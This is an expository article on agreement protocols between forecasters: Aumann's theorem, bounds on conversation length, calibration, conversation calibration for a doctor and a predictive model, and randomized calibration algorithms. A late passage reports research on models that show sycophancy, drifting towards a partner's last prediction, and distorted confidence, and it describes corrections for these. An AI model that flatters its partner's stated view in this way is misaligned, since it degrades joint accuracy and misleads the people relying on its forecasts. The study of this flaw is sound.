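# How learning agents that predict together repeatedly come to agree, and when their agreement is accurate

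## Forecasting, calibration and Aumann's agreement theorem

Two forecasters who see different facts about the same case will often disagree. They can narrow the gap by exchanging predictions, without sharing those facts. The mathematical theory of such exchanges began with *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), in which the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational agents with the same starting beliefs cannot knowingly hold different probabilities for the same event. Since 2024, computer scientists have rebuilt much of the theory for agents that are less than perfectly rational, but that predict every day, learn the outcomes and keep certain average errors small. The main questions are how soon such agents agree and whether the prediction they agree on is accurate.

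### A doctor and a diagnostic model

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) starts with a doctor who works with a predictive model. The model was trained on data from far more patients than any doctor will meet, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter into a database, such as how a patient reacts to touch. So even if the model is more accurate on average, the doctor should not follow it for every patient.

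Call the doctor Alice and the model Bob. Each day brings one patient, and the two have to estimate the risk that this patient develops sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Alice observes some facts about the patient (her features) and Bob receives others, such as laboratory values. They then speak in turn, one prediction per round. Suppose Alice opens with 0.30 in round 1 and Bob answers 0.60 in round 2. Alice moves to 0.50, Bob to 0.52. If they have fixed a tolerance of ε = 0.05 beforehand, the conversation stops there, because two successive predictions now differ by less than ε. This is ε-agreement. Later both learn the outcome, 1 for sepsis and 0 for none, and the day ends. (The theory allows any outcome between 0 and 1, so the quantity could also be a proportion.)

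Squared error, the squared difference between prediction and outcome, measures how accurate a prediction was. If the patient develops sepsis, Alice's opening prediction of 0.30 has a squared error of 0.49, and Bob's closing prediction of 0.52 has a squared error of about 0.23. If the patient stays well, Alice's error is 0.09 and Bob's is about 0.27. A single day is very weak evidence of how well they predict, so the theory adds up squared error over many days.

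It also has to specify how the patients' cases are generated. In the batch setting, a single fixed but unknown distribution generates every case independently. The online adversarial setting drops that assumption and lets an opponent who has seen every earlier prediction and outcome choose each day's features and outcome, even if the aim is to make the forecasters do badly. A real hospital doesn't face such an opponent, but a guarantee that holds against one also holds when a new strain of infection arrives or the hospital starts admitting a different kind of patient, without anyone having to model those changes in advance.

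### What calibration measures, and what it misses

If no distribution generates the patients, there is no true probability of sepsis for a forecast of 0.52 to match. Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026) point out in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* that no two patients share exactly the same medical history and sequence of readings, so even without an adversary, nobody can check one patient's risk by repeating the trial. We can only check average outcomes over groups of days. A forecaster is calibrated if the average outcome is p on the days when the forecast is p.

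Suppose three forecasters see the same twenty patients, one a day, and eight of the patients develop sepsis. These eight include one of the ten patients who look healthy and seven of the ten who look sick.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Days | Sepsis cases | Average outcome | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Discerning | 0.7 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |
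| Alarmist | 0.2 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Alarmist | 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Base-rate | 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 0.4 | 0 |

The last column holds the terms of the expected calibration error, the standard measure. For each value p that the forecaster used, add up p − y over the days with that prediction, where y is the outcome, and drop the sign. Then sum over the values:

ECE = Σₚ | Σ (p − y) |, where the inner sum runs over the days with prediction p.

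The alarmist's calibration error totals 3, or 0.15 per day, and the other two forecasters score zero. The base-rate forecaster says 0.4 every morning without looking at the patient, so these forecasts don't help the hospital tell who is ill. Squared error penalizes this. Over the twenty days it totals 3.0 for the discerning forecaster, 3.5 for the alarmist and 4.8 for the base-rate forecaster, so the alarmist beats the base-rate forecaster despite being miscalibrated. The statistician A. P. Dawid noted in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a weather forecaster could pass the calibration test by always quoting the long-run frequency of rain.

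Calibration still helps accuracy. On a group of n days with prediction p and average outcome m, the squared error is n(p − m)² plus the squared error of predicting m. Replacing p with m removes the first term. For the alarmist, this reduces the squared error by 10 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.5, which is exactly the gap to the discerning forecaster. Most of the proofs about agreement depend on this identity.

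Calibration also makes forecasts safe to act on, in a limited sense. Collina and colleagues prove that someone who takes the forecasts at face value and picks the best action accordingly does almost as well as under any other rule that chooses actions from the forecast alone. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most twice the per-day calibration error. This guarantee doesn't cover rules that also use other information. Alice has examined the patient, and Bob's calibration alone gives her no reason to ignore what she saw, which is why the two need a conversation.

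Expected calibration error can change greatly when the forecasts barely change. If the base-rate forecaster says 0.4001 on the first day, 0.4002 on the second, and so on, no value repeats, so each day is its own group and the error rises from 0 to about 9.6. Distance to calibration, the total change needed to make a sequence of predictions perfectly calibrated, stays at or below 0.021 in the same example. Work on agreement mostly uses distance to calibration.

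### Aumann's theorem

Aumann's setting has one case and no learning from earlier cases. Alice and Bob start with a common prior, meaning the same probability distribution over the possible states of the world. Alice's information divides these states into cells. She finds out which cell contains the true state and updates by Bayes' rule to get a posterior probability for the event they are predicting. Bob does the same with different cells.

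The theorem also depends on common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge between Alice and Bob if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if they are based on different information.

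The proof starts with the smallest set P of states that contains the true state and does not split any of Alice's or Bob's cells. If Alice's posterior is common knowledge, it is the same number, a, in each of her cells inside P. The probability of the event given P is a weighted average of her posteriors in those cells, so it is also a. The same argument with Bob's cells and his posterior b shows that this probability is b, so a = b. Aumann called the result "mathematically trivial" once the framework is in place.

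Aumann's theorem requires the posteriors to be common knowledge. A four-state example of his, recast here in medical terms, shows that two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. There are four equally likely types of patient, and types 1 and 4 develop sepsis. Alice's examination shows her whether the patient belongs to types 1 and 2 or to types 3 and 4. Bob's data show him only whether the patient is type 4. Today's patient is type 1, so Alice's posterior probability of sepsis is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's posterior, but the posteriors are not common knowledge, because Bob cannot rule out type 3, and with a type 3 patient Alice would not know whether Bob's posterior was 1/3 or 1.

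Alice and Bob now take turns announcing their forecasts. Alice says 1/2, which tells Bob nothing because she would say it about any patient. Bob says 1/3, which publicly rules out type 4. Alice then repeats 1/2, which rules out type 3, because she would now have said 0 for a type 3 patient. Bob therefore moves to 1/2.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such an exchange always ends in a common posterior if the agents share a prior and each agent's partition has finitely many cells. Each announcement that the listener could not have predicted rules out some states, and with finitely many cells this can happen only finitely many times. Once every announcement is predictable, the posteriors are common knowledge and Aumann's theorem applies. For any n, they construct a case in which the agents repeat the same differing posteriors for n − 1 steps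 and then agree. They also note that the agreed posterior can differ from the one the agents would have reached by pooling their information.

Real conversations don't produce exact common knowledge, because they are noisy and nobody has infinitely many layers of knowledge about anyone else. But an approximate form is enough to rule out large disagreement. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) defines such a form and shows that if people share a prior, the gap between their posteriors stays within a bound set by the size of the approximation.

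### How long the conversation takes

A guarantee of eventual agreement is little use if agreement takes a million rounds. *The Complexity of Agreement*, written by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson two decades after Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, bounds the number of messages two Bayesians need. If Alice and Bob take turns announcing their current expectations, then after at most 1/(δε²) messages they agree within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound does not depend on how many facts either of them knows or on the complexity of the prior. Aaronson had expected to find that conversations might have to be extremely long, which would have explained why honest people go on disagreeing.

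The argument tracks one quantity, the average over the prior of the squared prediction. Suppose Alice announces a, and Bob, after hearing it, moves to b. Over all the states in which Alice would have announced a, Bob's new prediction averages to exactly a, since Bob now knows everything that her number revealed. It follows that

average of (b − a)² = average of b² − average of a².

If the two still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the left side exceeds δε², so a single message has raised the average squared prediction by more than δε². Predictions lie between 0 and 1, so this average can never exceed 1, and it can rise by that amount at most 1/(δε²) times.

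For a Bayesian with a correct prior, the expected squared error equals a constant minus this quantity. Each message that reveals a substantial disagreement therefore reduces the expected error of the next prediction. Because this error cannot fall below zero, the agents eventually stop disagreeing substantially.

The bound is 64 messages when ε = δ = 1/4 and 1,000 when ε = δ = 0.1. Aaronson shows that agents need only a constant factor more messages if they send two bits at a time ("high", "low" or "medium", relative to what an outside listener would expect) instead of long numbers. He also built cases in which taking turns uses almost 1/ε² messages, because each announcement settles one disagreement and creates another. In those cases, a different protocol, in which the agents blur their messages with gradually increasing noise, finishes in two messages. The bound is therefore nearly tight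 for the plain back-and-forth exchange, but nobody has shown that every protocol must be that slow.

The probability in the phrase "with probability 1 − δ" is calculated from the shared prior. If that prior is wrong about the world, Alice and Bob will expect to agree soon but may not, because most of the cases they encounter may be ones they thought extremely unlikely. Aaronson says that in that situation it seems difficult to prove anything.

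### Two objections

The results so far concern ideal Bayesians. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) raises the questions of how the parties would carry out Bayesian updates in complex settings and why they would share the same, perfect prior.

Updating on another agent's probability is hard because different evidence can produce the same probability. Aumann gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Alice tosses it once and sees heads, so her probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3. It would also be 2/3 if she had tossed it four times and seen three heads. When Bob hears "2/3", the right response depends on how many tosses Alice may have had, so he needs a prior over the number of tosses as well as the bias. He then needs a prior over what Alice will infer from his reply. If the relevant facts are n yes-or-no items,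 the prior covers 2ⁿ states, and Aaronson's illustration uses n = 10,000.

Aaronson found a way for agents with limited computing power to imitate the Bayesian conversation so closely that a referee with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the difference. The agents must be able to draw random samples from their own posterior and from each other's. The number of calls to the sampling routines does not depend on n, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶) and already exceeds 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ for the very loose target ε = δ = 1/2. No hospital could run such a procedure, but Aaronson took the result as evidence that computation is no fundamental barrier, reasoning that a first algorithm is often very wasteful and later ones improve on it.

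Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard*, proved that Bayesian updating on a network is NP-hard even when agents reveal their full posteriors, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Approximating the posterior is also NP-hard, because it is NP-hard even to tell whether the posterior concentrates on one state or on another. Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard*, proved a stronger result for agents who announce only the state they find most likely. Their updating problem is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The 2017 paper does give an efficient algorithm for transitive networks (roughly, those where agents can also see whatever their neighbours see). Because these theorems concern networks, they do not prove that a conversation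 between one doctor and one model is intractable, and the obstacle in that case is the size of the prior.

The second objection, that people may not share a common prior, is more fundamental. Some theorists have defended the common prior as a requirement of reason. Aumann cites John Harsanyi's view that people who have received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aaronson takes a related argument from Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson: whatever made two people's priors differ was itself an experience, so their priors were the same before it. Aaronson follows this argument as far back as DNA and then rejects the assumption. He says that Sunday school lessons to some extent set children's priors, rather than leading them to update a shared prior over possible religions.

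He also uses an example to show how far the assumption is from ordinary conversation. Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. If both are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect her reply to move Bob, on average, all the way to 90%, which hardly anyone expects when entering an argument.

The case for assuming a common prior is weaker still when one agent is a person and the other a machine. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) drops the assumption, arguing that AI systems cannot be expected to start out sharing a prior with every human on every task. In the sepsis example, a shared and correct prior would have to specify how often each impression Alice might form at the bedside occurs with each possible laboratory report and outcome. Nobody has recorded Alice's impressions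 in that form, so Bob could not have learned such a prior from data, and Alice could not write it down. Talking about it would not help much either, because if they could exchange that much information, they could exchange the features instead.

### What survives without the prior

Dawid's 1982 paper suggests that calibration is the part of Bayesian rationality to keep. He considered a forecaster who holds a probability distribution over everything that might happen, forecasts from it each day by exact updating, and sees each outcome before making the next forecast. Test days can be selected by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knows before the outcome. Dawid proved that the forecaster must assign probability one to the claim that, if the rule selects infinitely many days, the difference between the average forecast and the average outcome on those days shrinks to zero. When the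 rule selects the days with forecasts close to 0.7, this result is calibration at 0.7.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) found in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a forecaster who gets daily feedback, and so knows all previous outcomes, always expects to be calibrated. Without that feedback, a forecaster expects to be calibrated only under special conditions.

A forecaster who expects to be calibrated may not be. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, imagined someone who is certain of rain on every odd-numbered day and certain of none on every even-numbered day. Those beliefs are coherent, but they will soon prove wrong. To be calibrated, a forecaster also needs a correct prior. If the data come from a distribution that the forecaster's model includes, and the prior does not exclude it, then under mild conditions the forecasts will almost surely be calibrated.

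Dawid found his own theorem troubling because it implies that a coherent forecaster must give zero probability to being miscalibrated, so no track record, however bad, can justify a correction. He thought forecasters should treat their own beliefs like a statistical system for medical diagnosis, and revise or discard them once the record turns bad, even though this breaks the Bayesian rules. An agent that follows this advice needs a record of past predictions and outcomes, but not a correct prior or one it shares with other agents.

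Dawid's theorem applies to conversations because the test days can be chosen using anything known before the outcome, including what the agents have said. One test could use only the days on which Bob has just said 0.6 and Alice answers 0.5, and a Bayesian with a correct prior would pass it. The only part of Bayesian rationality that Collina and colleagues (2024) require is that each agent pass approximate tests of this kind, a condition they call conversation calibration.

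## How calibrated agents reach agreement within a conversation

A single conversation is not enough to tell whether an agent is calibrated. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina and colleagues therefore study a protocol in which Alice and Bob hold a conversation every day, each about a new case. Conversation calibration is a property of the accumulated record of these conversations.

### The protocol

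Each day follows the pattern of the earlier sepsis example. Alice speaks in the odd rounds and Bob in the even ones, until they reach ε-agreement or a maximum number of rounds. The last prediction is the day's answer, and both agents then learn the outcome. In the original paper, the machine speaks first and the human replies, but the proof works the same way in either order.

The speaker in each round may use their own features, everything either agent has said that day, and the full record of earlier conversations and outcomes, but not the other agent's features. Both agents know the last two predictions, so they can tell when to stop without a referee. Each message is a single number, and Collina and colleagues note in *Collaborative Prediction* that the agents can send it with limited precision, so messages don't get longer when the agents have more features.

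Bob learns the outcome only after a conversation ends. To judge how far to trust Alice when she says 0.7, he therefore has to rely on earlier days when she said something similar and he later learned the outcome.

Conversations vary in length, which makes rounds hard to compare. The paper therefore carries forward the final prediction of any conversation that has ended. For example, the squared error at round 6 covers all T days, using the newest prediction on days when the agents are still talking and the final prediction on the others.

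### Calibration given the previous prediction

Bob is conversation calibrated if, for every even round k and every pair of values v and p,

Σ (p − y) = 0,

where the sum runs over the days on which the conversation reached round k, Alice said v in round k − 1 and Bob answered p in round k. In other words, the average outcome on those days is p. Alice has to meet the same condition in the odd rounds, with the roles exchanged. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, restate the condition for data from a fixed distribution: given the last two predictions, the probability of the outcome equals the more recent one. For the opening prediction, which has no predecessor, they use ordinary calibration.

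*Collaborative Prediction via Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Goel, 2025) illustrates conversation calibration with five days of conversation. On days 1, 2 and 3, Alice opens with similar predictions of 22%, 23% and 25%, and Bob answers 49%, 25% and 52%. Days 1 and 3 are therefore in the same group, and if Bob is conversation calibrated, the outcome on days like these should average roughly 50%. Day 2 is in a different group because Bob's answer was different. The days are regrouped in each round. By round 4, Bob predicts 71% on day 1 and 32% on day 3, so those days are no longer in the same group.

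Requiring only that each agent be calibrated in each round, regardless of what the other agent said, would be too weak. Suppose that, for the twenty sepsis patients in the earlier table, Alice is the discerning forecaster, who says 0.1 or 0.7, and Bob is the base-rate forecaster, who always says 0.4. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Bob's answers raise the total squared error from 3.0 to 4.8 and leave the two agents 0.3 apart on every patient. Conversation calibration rules this out because seven patients develop sepsis on the ten days when Alice has just said 0.7, so Bob's 0.4 is too low by 0.3 on average on those days.

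Bob could also try to be calibrated given everything the two of them have said that day. A Bayesian with a correct prior would manage this, but an agent who has to learn from past days would soon have too little data. Suppose both agents round their predictions to ten possible values. By round 7 they have made six predictions, so there are a million possible transcripts, and in 10,000 days Bob could see at most 1% of them. If he conditions only on Alice's last prediction, he has ten cases to track in each round, however long the conversation gets. In their tutorial, Collina and colleagues condition on adjacent rounds instead of the full transcript for this reason.

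This weaker condition is enough for the proof of fast agreement, which only compares each prediction with the one just before it. But the condition still allows mistakes. Bob may predict too high whenever Alice has lowered her prediction twice in a row, as long as he predicts too low on other days with the same last two predictions.

Even grouping days by Alice's last prediction is too fine if she never repeats a number exactly, because each of Bob's groups would then contain a single day. The formal definition therefore divides the range from 0 to 1 into buckets of equal width g. With g = 0.1, predictions of 0.62 and 0.68 fall into the same bucket, so Bob can treat them alike.

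Let S(k, i) be the set of days on which the conversation reaches round k and Alice's prediction in round k − 1 falls into bucket i. Bob is (f, g)-conversation calibrated if, for every even round k and every bucket i,

CalDist(Bob's round-k predictions on S(k, i), outcomes on S(k, i)) ≤ f(|S(k, i)|).

Here CalDist is the distance to calibration, |S(k, i)| is the number of days in the set, and f is the error that the definition allows over that many days. If f(n) is the square root of n, for example, Bob's total error may keep growing, but his error per day shrinks towards zero. The bucket width g can also shrink when T is larger. With narrower buckets, Bob knows more exactly what Alice said but has fewer days in each bucket to learn from.

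The days in S(k, i) are a biased sample of all days. A conversation reaches round 5 only if the agents failed to agree in rounds 2, 3 and 4, which probably happens more often with difficult patients. Alice's predictions in round 5 have to be calibrated on the patients whose conversations get that far, and a good record on easy patients doesn't make up for errors there.

### How a calibrated reply lowers the error

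Take the n days on which Alice said v and Bob then answered p, and assume for now that Bob is perfectly calibrated given Alice's exact prediction. On a day with outcome y, the difference between their squared errors is

(v − y)² − (p − y)² = (v − p)² + 2(v − p)(p − y).

Now add this up over the n days. The last term becomes 2(v − p) times the sum of p − y, and that sum is zero because Bob is calibrated on exactly these days. What remains is

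Alice's squared error − Bob's squared error = n(v − p)².

This follows from arithmetic on the record, without using probabilities, so it holds even if an opponent picked every outcome. An opponent can make it harder for Bob to stay calibrated, but if he stays calibrated, his reply is at least as accurate on average as the prediction he replied to.

Suppose Alice says 0.7 on 100 days, and 70 of the patients develop sepsis. Her squared error is 70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49 = 21. Bob's laboratory data let him split these days into two groups:

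| Bob's answer | Days | Sepsis cases | Alice's squared error | Bob's squared error | n(v − p)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 7.8 | 5.4 | 60 × 0.2² = 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 16 | 13.2 | 9.6 | 40 × 0.3² = 3.6 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 21.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 |

Bob's answers are calibrated, since 54 of 60 is 0.9 and 16 of 40 is 0.4. They lower the total squared error by 6. This reduction grows with the square of the disagreement, so a disagreement of 0.3 lowers the error nine times as much as a disagreement of 0.1 on the same number of days.

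The calculation holds whatever Alice predicts. Suppose she had said 0.8 on those 100 days, which is too high. Her squared error would have been 22, and the same answers from Bob would have lowered it by 60 × 0.1² + 40 × 0.4² = 7. Removing Alice's bias accounts for 1 of those 7 points, and Bob's ability to tell the patients apart accounts for the other 6. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) splits squared error the same way, into a calibration score that measures bias and a refinement score that measures how well a forecaster sorts days into groups with different outcomes.

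Calibeating means removing a forecaster's calibration error without losing the forecaster's expertise, and a simple procedure does this for any forecast. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) describes the result as beating the original forecast by at least that forecast's calibration score. A conversation-calibrated Bob calibeats Alice every time he speaks. Even with no useful features of his own, he could answer 0.7 whenever she says 0.8 and gain the one point.

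### From one reply to a bound on the number of rounds

The 100 days, with Alice again predicting 0.7, can also illustrate how a conversation ends. Let the tolerance be ε = 0.15. Suppose Alice has noticed something at the bedside that matters only when the laboratory data look reassuring. It did not affect her opening prediction, but she can use it once Bob predicts 0.4.

| Round | Speaker | Predictions | Squared error over all 100 days | Conversations that end |
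|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 0.7 on 100 days | 21.0 | 0 |
| 2 | Bob | 0.9 on 60 days, 0.4 on 40 | 15.0 | 0 |
| 3 | Alice | 0.9 on 60 days, 0.3 on 30, 0.7 on 10 | 13.8 | 90 |
| 4 | Bob | 0.7 on the remaining 10 days | 13.8 | 10 |

In round 3 Alice accepts Bob's prediction of 0.9. She splits the 40 days on which he predicted 0.4 into two groups, predicting 0.3 on 30 days, which have nine cases of sepsis, and 0.7 on the other 10, which have seven. Her predictions are calibrated on both groups. The conversation ends there for the 30 days, since 0.3 is within 0.15 of 0.4. On the 10 days Bob has nothing to add and accepts 0.7.

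The general argument uses the same trade-off. If most new predictions are within ε of the previous ones, most of the running conversations end. If most are further away, the squared error drops by at least ε² for each of those days. Neither can go on for long, because a conversation ends only once and squared error cannot fall below zero.

We can turn this into a bound by counting only the days on which the agents keep talking. A conversation continues past round k only if the predictions in rounds k − 1 and k differ by at least ε. The identity above then implies that round k lowers the total squared error by at least ε² times the number of conversations that continue past it. Conversations that end in round k cannot raise the total, and those that ended earlier don't change it.

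Now suppose that more than δT of the T conversations are still running after round K. At least as many were running after every earlier round, so each round from 2 to K lowered the total by more than ε²δT. The total after Alice's opening predictions was at most T, because no single squared error exceeds 1. It follows that

(K − 1) × ε²δT < T, and so K < 1 + 1/(ε²δ).

Goel divides the largest possible average squared error, 1, by the drop in each round, ε²δ. Collina and colleagues point out that treating rounds that end conversations separately from rounds that lower the error would add a log(1/δ) term. Counting only the days on which the conversation continues avoids this term.

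So far the agents have been perfectly calibrated given each other's exact predictions. The formal theorem allows for approximate calibration and for buckets. If Alice is conversation calibrated with error function f_A and bucket width g_A, and Bob with f_B and g_B, then on at least a 1 − δ share of the T days they reach ε-agreement within K rounds, where

K ≤ 1 / (ε²δ − β(T)) and

β(T) = 3 [ g_A + g_B + f_A(g_A T)/(g_A T) + f_B(g_B T)/(g_B T) ].

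The term β(T) accounts for the error from the approximations and is subtracted from the gain in every round. Buckets add to it because v varies slightly among the days in a group, so the term 2(v − p)(p − y) no longer cancels exactly. Since v is within g/2 of the middle of its bucket, the remainder is at most g per day. The terms containing f come from miscalibration. There are 1/g buckets, and an agent's distance to calibration, summed over them, is at most f(gT)/g. Moving predictions by that total distance changes the squared error by at most a small multiple of it.

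β(T) stays small only if the buckets are very narrow. With ε = δ = 0.1, each round is guaranteed to lower the average squared error by only 0.001, and the two bucket widths alone cancel that reduction unless they are below about 1/6,000. This is one reason the guarantee takes so many days to apply. Once β(T) falls to half of ε²δ, the bound becomes 2/(ε²δ).

With ε = δ = 0.1, nine out of ten conversations end within 1,000 rounds in the limit of perfect calibration, and within 2,000 rounds once there have been enough days. Both limits are too long to be practical for doctors, but they describe the worst case. For the 100 patients above, with ε = 0.15 and δ = 0.1, Alice and Bob needed four rounds, while the limit is 444.

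Even as a worst case, 1,000 rounds is an overestimate. Bob's first reply is already calibrated, and a calibrated forecaster's average squared error is at most 0.25, the score for saying 0.5 about something that happens half the time. At a reduction of 0.001 per round, the error can fall for only about 250 more rounds.

The bound matches the one Aaronson derived for two Bayesians, but with squared error on the recorded days in place of his average over a common prior. It probably can't be improved much, because Bayesians with a correct prior are conversation calibrated in the long run, and Aaronson found cases in which they use almost 1/ε² messages when they take turns. A much better bound would therefore require the agents to talk in a different way or meet a stronger condition.

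By the second half of the theorem, conversations can last long only if they make the predictions more accurate. If at least δT of the conversations reach round k, where k is one of Bob's rounds, the average squared error at that round is lower by about k(ε²δ − β(T)) than after either Alice's opening predictions or Bob's first replies. For example, with ε = δ = 0.1 and negligible β(T), if a tenth of the conversations go on for 100 rounds, the average squared error over all days falls by about 0.1.

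(The informal version in the paper's introduction has the gain growing with 1/(ε²δ), which is impossible for a quantity that never exceeds 1. The proof also ends with a plus sign in front of β(T) where the theorem correctly has a minus.)

### Which days and which predictions the theorem covers

The theorem does not cover a δ share of the days, and the agents cannot choose which days those are. With δ = 0.1, the exceptions could include every patient with some rare infection, if Alice and Bob keep disagreeing about that infection. Lowering δ to 0.01 would leave fewer exceptions, but it would multiply the bound by ten, to 10,000 rounds for ε = 0.1.

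The gain in accuracy is also an average. On the 60 days when Alice predicted 0.7 and Bob then predicted 0.9, six patients stayed well, and for each of them the squared error rose from 0.49 to 0.81. Alice and Bob cannot tell on the day whether the conversation is moving their predictions closer to the outcome.

Predictions converge from round to round within a day, but the theorem does not imply that they converge from one day to the next. In the sample conversation in the tutorial by Collina and colleagues, the doctor and the model start at 10% and 95%, move to 35% and 68%, and settle on 65%. Even after years of working together, their first predictions may still be that far apart, because they see different things about each patient.

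The theorem also doesn't ensure that an agreement would survive further discussion, since the conversation stops the first time two successive predictions are close. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) study Bayesian agents who have to settle on an action. They call agreement brittle if further discussion could undo it, and define lasting agreement as the point after which the agreed action would never change, however long the agents went on. In some of their examples, the number of rounds needed to reach lasting agreement grows in proportion to the number of different observations an agent might have made, and the agents would need far less communication if they told each other outright what they saw.

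Agents may also agree after sharing very little information. If Alice's opening predictions are calibrated, Bob can repeat them. He is then conversation calibrated too, and every conversation ends in round 2 without any contribution from him.

### When only one agent is calibrated

Each reduction in squared error depends only on the agent who is speaking, but the bound on the number of rounds depends on both agents. Suppose Alice never changes her mind on the 100 days when she opens with 0.7. Bob answers 0.9 on 60 of those days and 0.4 on the other 40, which lowers the squared error from 21 to 15. In round 3 Alice says 0.7 again on all 100 days, and the error returns to 21. Bob repeats his answers in round 4 and lowers it to 15 again. The error alternates this way for as long as they keep talking, so Bob's reductions alone don't limit the number of rounds.

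Alice passes the ordinary calibration test throughout, since 70 of the 100 patients develop sepsis. But she is not calibrated given what Bob has just said. On days when he has said 0.9, she still says 0.7, although 90% of those patients develop sepsis.

Bob can end the stalemate by adopting Alice's prediction, but this may increase his error. Suppose he answers 0.7 on all 100 days in round 4. He is still conversation calibrated, because 70% of the patients for whom Alice has just predicted 0.7 develop sepsis. The two now agree, but their total squared error is 21, while Bob's was 15 in round 2. Bob's calibration guarantees that his reply is on average at least as accurate as the prediction Alice has just made. It guarantees the same relative to his own earlier predictions only if Alice is calibrated too.

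Stubbornness is an extreme case. Shi and colleagues analyze two milder faults that researchers have documented in language models: stating probabilities that are too extreme or too cautious, and sycophancy, here a pull towards whatever the partner has just said. Suppose that p is the probability Bob should report, given his features and what he has heard, and v is Alice's last prediction. In their model Bob instead reports

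1/2 + c(p − 1/2) + λ(v − 1/2).

An accurate report has c = 1 and λ = 0. Suppose instead that c = 2 and λ = 0.5, and Alice has just said 0.8. If Bob's accurate report would be 0.6, he says 0.5 + 2(0.6 − 0.5) + 0.5(0.8 − 0.5) = 0.85.

The researchers tested the effect on small mazes. Each agent, a small neural network trained for the task, saw half of the cells, and the agents exchanged probabilities for the next move over four rounds. With undistorted reports, the agents solved a larger share of the mazes each round. When the researchers distorted the confidence of the reports, with or without the pull towards the partner, performance fell sharply and kept getting worse as the conversation continued.

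The researchers then trained a correction on past reports and outcomes. When only the confidence was distorted, a correction based on the current report alone recovered a substantial part of the loss. When both faults were present, a correction that also used the previous round's report recovered nearly all of it. The previous report helps because many combinations of Bob's evidence and Alice's influence could produce a report of 0.85. Someone who knows that Alice had just said 0.8, and has learned c and λ from the record, can use the formula to subtract her influence and get back to 0.6.

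## Algorithms that keep an agent calibrated against any sequence of outcomes

The bound on the number of rounds holds only if Alice and Bob are both conversation calibrated. An engineer can program Bob, though not a human doctor, to meet this condition whatever Alice says and however the outcomes arise. The main component is an algorithm for a forecaster who has no partner and faces an opponent who chooses the outcomes. Such an algorithm exists, which is surprising because the opponent seems to have an easy way to make the forecaster miscalibrated.

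### Why a deterministic forecaster fails

Suppose Bob's program is deterministic, so that the same record of past days always produces the same forecast. An opponent who knows the program can then work out each forecast before choosing the outcome. Dawid described a simple strategy for such an opponent in 1985. In the sepsis setting, the opponent chooses sepsis whenever Bob's forecast is below 0.5 and no sepsis otherwise.

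Every forecast then misses by at least 0.5. The misses at any one forecast value all go in the same direction, so they never cancel, and the expected calibration error is at least T/2 after T days. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no Bayesian prior can guarantee calibration on every possible sequence of outcomes.

Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can win this game by randomizing. The opponent may know Bob's program and everything that has happened so far, but not the result of today's random draw. If Bob chooses at random between 0.4 and 0.5, the opponent cannot pick an outcome that is wrong for whichever value Bob announces. If Bob randomizes with the right probabilities, the gap between his forecasts and the observed frequencies shrinks towards zero.

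### Betting on the forecaster's biases

In their 2026 tutorial, Collina and colleagues explain how Bob's program can find the right probabilities by simulating a critic, whom they call a "hater", who bets on Bob's biases. One bet is that Bob is too low when he says 0.4. It pays y − 0.4 on those days and nothing on other days. The opposite bet pays 0.4 − y.

The critic spreads money over many such bets with a no-regret algorithm, a standard method that does almost as well in the long run as the best single bet in hindsight. If Bob's record had a large bias, some bet would have made a lot of money, and the critic would have made nearly as much. So if Bob keeps the critic from making much money, his record has no large bias.

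Bob sees the bets before he speaks. If he knew today's probability of sepsis, he could announce it, and every bet would be fair. He doesn't know it, but the minimax theorem for zero-sum games implies that some random choice of forecast protects him just as well. Suppose the critic's bets pay 0.6(y − 0.4) if Bob says 0.4 and 0.3(0.5 − y) if he says 0.5. Bob says 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3. The critic's expected gain is then

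(1/3) × 0.6(y − 0.4) + (2/3) × 0.3(0.5 − y) = 0.2(y − 0.4) + 0.2(0.5 − y) = 0.02.

The expected gain does not depend on the outcome y, so the opponent cannot influence it. The remaining gain comes from the gap between 0.4 and 0.5 and shrinks on a finer grid. Bob can always find a single safe forecast or a suitable pair of neighbouring values. If the critic bets that 0 is too high or that 1 is too low, Bob announces that value and the critic cannot win. Otherwise the bets must switch from "too low" to "too high" between two neighbouring values, and Bob mixes between them. Foster used this kind of mixing in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (1999).

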